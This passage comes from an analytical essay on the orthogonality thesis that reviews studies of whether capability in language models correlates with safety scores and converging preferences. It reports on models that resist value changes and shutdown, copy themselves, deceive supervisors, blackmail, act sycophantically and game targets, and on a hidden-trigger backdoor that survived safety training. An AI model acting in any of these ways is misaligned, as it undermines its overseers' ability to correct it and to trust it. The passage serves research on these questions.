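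If the count were 0 instead of 5, the missing combination might be impossible, or perhaps nobody wanted to build it. Most developers want systems that people can live with, which could produce a strong correlation even if harmful goals were just as easy to combine with high capability. A correlation of zero wouldn't establish the thesis either, because it doesn't cover goals that no system in the collection has. A single highly capable system with a bizarre final goal would be better evidence, though we would learn almost nothing from it about how often to expect such systems. The philosophical arguments in the previous section don't settle that question either.

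Goals also have no natural order, so a researcher who wants to correlate them with capability has to choose a scale. One option is to score how safely each model behaves and check whether the scores rise with capability. Another is to check for *convergence*, meaning that capable models' preferences resemble each other more than weak models' do. Models could converge without becoming safer, for instance if they all came to prefer the same harmful outcomes.

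### Safety scores and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of models' capability with their scores on safety benchmarks. It tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It combined the results into one capability score, a weighted sum that captured as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). It then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the rankings on a scale from −100% (opposite) to 100% (identical).

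| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

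The two highest correlations in the table come from tests of knowledge, and the negative ones come from tests of behaviour. More capable models were better at recognising what is right, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark. They mainly worry that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

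With 26 independent models and no real relationship, the measured correlation would typically differ from zero by about 20 percentage points. The correlation for sycophancy is more than three times that size. But models from the same developer tend to have similar faults, so these 26 provide less evidence than 26 independent models would.

Later comparisons found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests for risky tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable models and the riskiest, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much safer than most models at its level.

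*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between capability and safety can mislead when few models are tested. The researchers put models into fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between avoiding these actions and a general knowledge score was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, so the smaller sample made capable models look more worrying. In another test, R-Judge, models read records of what an agent did and decide whether each is unsafe. The correlation between general knowledge and recognising the harmless records was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20.

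The correlation depends on the scoring rule as much as on the sample. When Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge answers by accuracy on harmless and unsafe records together, the correlation with the knowledge test was 0.71 instead of 0.16.

The range of model sizes tested can reverse the sign of the correlation. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness in eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Among larger models from several other families, the correlation is above 0.78.

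### What else could produce these correlations

Developers may give their strongest models the most safety training. Suppose four models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and receive 1, 2, 3 and 4 months of safety training respectively. If each month adds ten points to a model's safety score, whatever its capability, safety and capability will be perfectly correlated. If every model received two months of training instead, their safety scores would all be equal.

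Comparing models within one family reduces this problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) makes this comparison for agents that can meet a performance target by breaking a rule, and assumes that developers trained the small and large versions in the same way. In the two families it compares, gpt-oss and Qwen3.6, misalignment rose with size in one and fell in the other. The paper suggests that greater capability can help a model either to game the target or to notice why it shouldn't, depending on which consideration influences its plan more. This reading is reasonable, but two families are too few to show which outcome is more common.

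Scores on tests of values also depend on skill. To flatter a user, a model must work out what the user thinks, so a weak model may seem less sycophantic only because it can't tell what that is. Gaining power in a text-based game requires some ability to play it. In the four rooms, an agent that wanted to be in A but kept getting lost would seem to have no preference.

Ren and colleagues' results on *calibration*, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, show how large this effect can be. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a model that states confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, it equals

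$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each states exactly that confidence. Both are perfectly candid about their uncertainty, so the first term is zero for both. But the second term gives the stronger model 0.09 and the weaker one 0.24. Across real chat models, calibration correlated with accuracy at 95.5% when Ren and colleagues used the Brier score, and at 20.1% when they used a measure based on the first term alone.

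### Whether capable models prefer the same things

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for convergence. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, for many different pairs. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ that best explained the model's choices through

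$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

This formula described the choices of more capable models better, so their preferences were more coherent. They also had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random between each pair of outcomes would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%.

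More capable models also had more similar utilities. Some of the shared tendencies are reassuring, such as a growing aversion to gaining power by force, but others, such as larger models' greater reluctance to accept future changes to their own values, are not. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learned from overlapping text. If so, the convergence may be due more to the text than to capability, and models trained on other texts might converge on different utilities.

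Measurement noise could also explain part of the convergence. Suppose two models have identical preferences, but half the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise. Their measured utilities would correlate at only 0.5. If noise fell to 5% in more capable versions, the correlation would rise to 0.95, even though the preferences hadn't changed. Because weaker models choose less consistently, researchers would need to correct for noise before concluding that preferences become more alike.

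Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether coherence rises with capability. For 100 of the outcomes, they created seven versions, each more desirable than the last, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations did this across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases.

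| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The medium-sized model did best in both columns, and time to reason helped more than size. The test is strict, because a model that chooses the seven versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time fails for the small dip from 50% to 48%. Most of the models' choices still followed the general order of the ladder. Ajayi and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the finding that a utility function fits capable models' choices well, but they show that a good fit can hide many small contradictions. Their comparison of sizes is less conclusive, because it relies mainly on one family of models and developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

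The measured preferences also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across settings, but the rate at which a model would trade one good for another changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A model that valued one life as much as ten others in one setting might therefore value it as much as about 25, or 4, in another. In a related test on attitudes to countries, the most capable model changed its rankings most between settings.

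A stated preference may not be a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In 51.2% of comparisons, judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the entry written for an outcome the model liked, which is no better than chance.

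Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They may not have believed in the sponsor, although a promise to fund something harmful did make their entries worse. They may also try equally hard for any acceptable cause. In each case, the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found may concern what models say when asked to choose, which differs from the final goals in Bostrom's thesis.

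### Changing one model's values

An experimenter can isolate the effect of values on capability by changing one model's values or instructions and testing its abilities before and after. Comparing different models can't do this, because they also differ in other ways.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested models on 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying themselves or deceiving their supervisors, and changed only the end of the prompt. The prompt ended either with an instruction to protect their ability to finish the task or with a ban on deception and resistance to shutdown. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed the unwanted behaviour in 81.69% of its answers with the first ending and 2.82% with the second.

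The smaller 4B version showed it 4.23% of the time with the second ending. Hoscilowicz notes that the larger model did slightly better, but the difference is about one answer. The large effect of the prompt is much more convincing, and it shows that the same trained model can behave in almost opposite ways, at least in written scenarios.

Hoscilowicz didn't test the model's other abilities under each prompt. Changing the prompt doesn't change the parameters, so restoring the old prompt restores whatever the model could do before. But the result concerns supplied instructions, as with the told agent in the four rooms, and the model's final goals, if it had any, may have stayed the same throughout.

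Further training can make a more lasting change. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews several such studies, some of which measured capability. In one, removing about 3% of a model's parameters badly weakened its safety behaviour without significantly reducing its usefulness, which suggests that a model can lose safe behaviour and keep its skill. In another, training on human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters worse at general tasks but improved models of 13 and 52 billion. This suggests that training for good behaviour can reduce skill in small models but not in large ones, although the large models may have improved simply because they became more willing to do the test tasks.

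Canale also mentions that training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned far beyond that task, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This is evidence that changing one of a model's values also changes others. It would count against orthogonality only if the misaligned model also lost ability that it would have kept after equally long harmless training.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, including in scenarios that weren't part of the training. So capability does not determine the preferences that capable models share, unless changing those preferences also makes a model less capable.

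Canale's own experiments ask how much effort such changes take as models grow. If $N$ is a model's size, the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target is assumed to follow

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}.$$

In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, $\alpha$ was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so correcting it took about $144^{0.48} \approx 11$ times the effort. For correcting false answers, $\alpha$ was −0.05, so the effort hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, $\alpha$ was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain for Canale to draw a conclusion. Effort also rose more steeply among the larger models, which makes it risky to extend these trends to frontier systems.

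These numbers measure only the effort needed to make models safer. To test the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, a researcher would also have to train models of the same sizes towards harmful or arbitrary goals. If the effort grew much faster with model size for those goals than for benign ones, and the tasks were otherwise equally hard, that would suggest a link between capability and values. Canale did plant one arbitrary behaviour, a hidden response to a trigger. A trainer who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour quickly, but it survived general safety training at four of the five sizes.

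### Learning values along with knowledge

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they learn values and knowledge from the same text. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms, so no system could score them all against a goal. A language model instead chooses continuations that are plausible given what people have written, and people mostly write as if murder were wrong. If asked to maximise paperclip production, it therefore suggests machinery and materials. It doesn't suggest feeding people into the factory, because that isn't a plausible next step.

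The calculation shows that an intelligent system needs some way of ignoring nearly all its options, but not that this filter has to be moral. Stockfish also ignores most possible continuations of a game, and it is designed only to win at chess. Which options are plausible also depends on the context, since people have written a great deal about crime, war and deceit. When Hoscilowicz's prompts changed the context by a sentence or two, behaviour that had been rare became the usual response. The argument is a good reason to expect decent behaviour by default, but a weaker reason to think that a system's knowledge can't be used for other ends.

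Ren and colleagues' results fit this more limited version. Moral knowledge rises with general knowledge, as one would expect if models learn both from the same text, but tendencies such as flattery can get worse.

The study that removed 3% of the parameters doesn't refute the stronger version. Canale notes that safety training often changes only the first few words of an answer, so removing its effects may leave untouched the values that a model absorbed from human text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes those deeper values as inseparable from knowledge.

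A better test would be to train otherwise identical models from scratch on several collections of text, each with the same facts, arguments and range of subjects but written from the standpoint of different values. Researchers would then compare the models on tasks that all of them were willing to do. If the models trained on callous or arbitrary values learned less, and the gap persisted in larger models, that would support the view that values and capability develop together. Equal scores would count against it, provided that other tests confirmed that the models' values differed.
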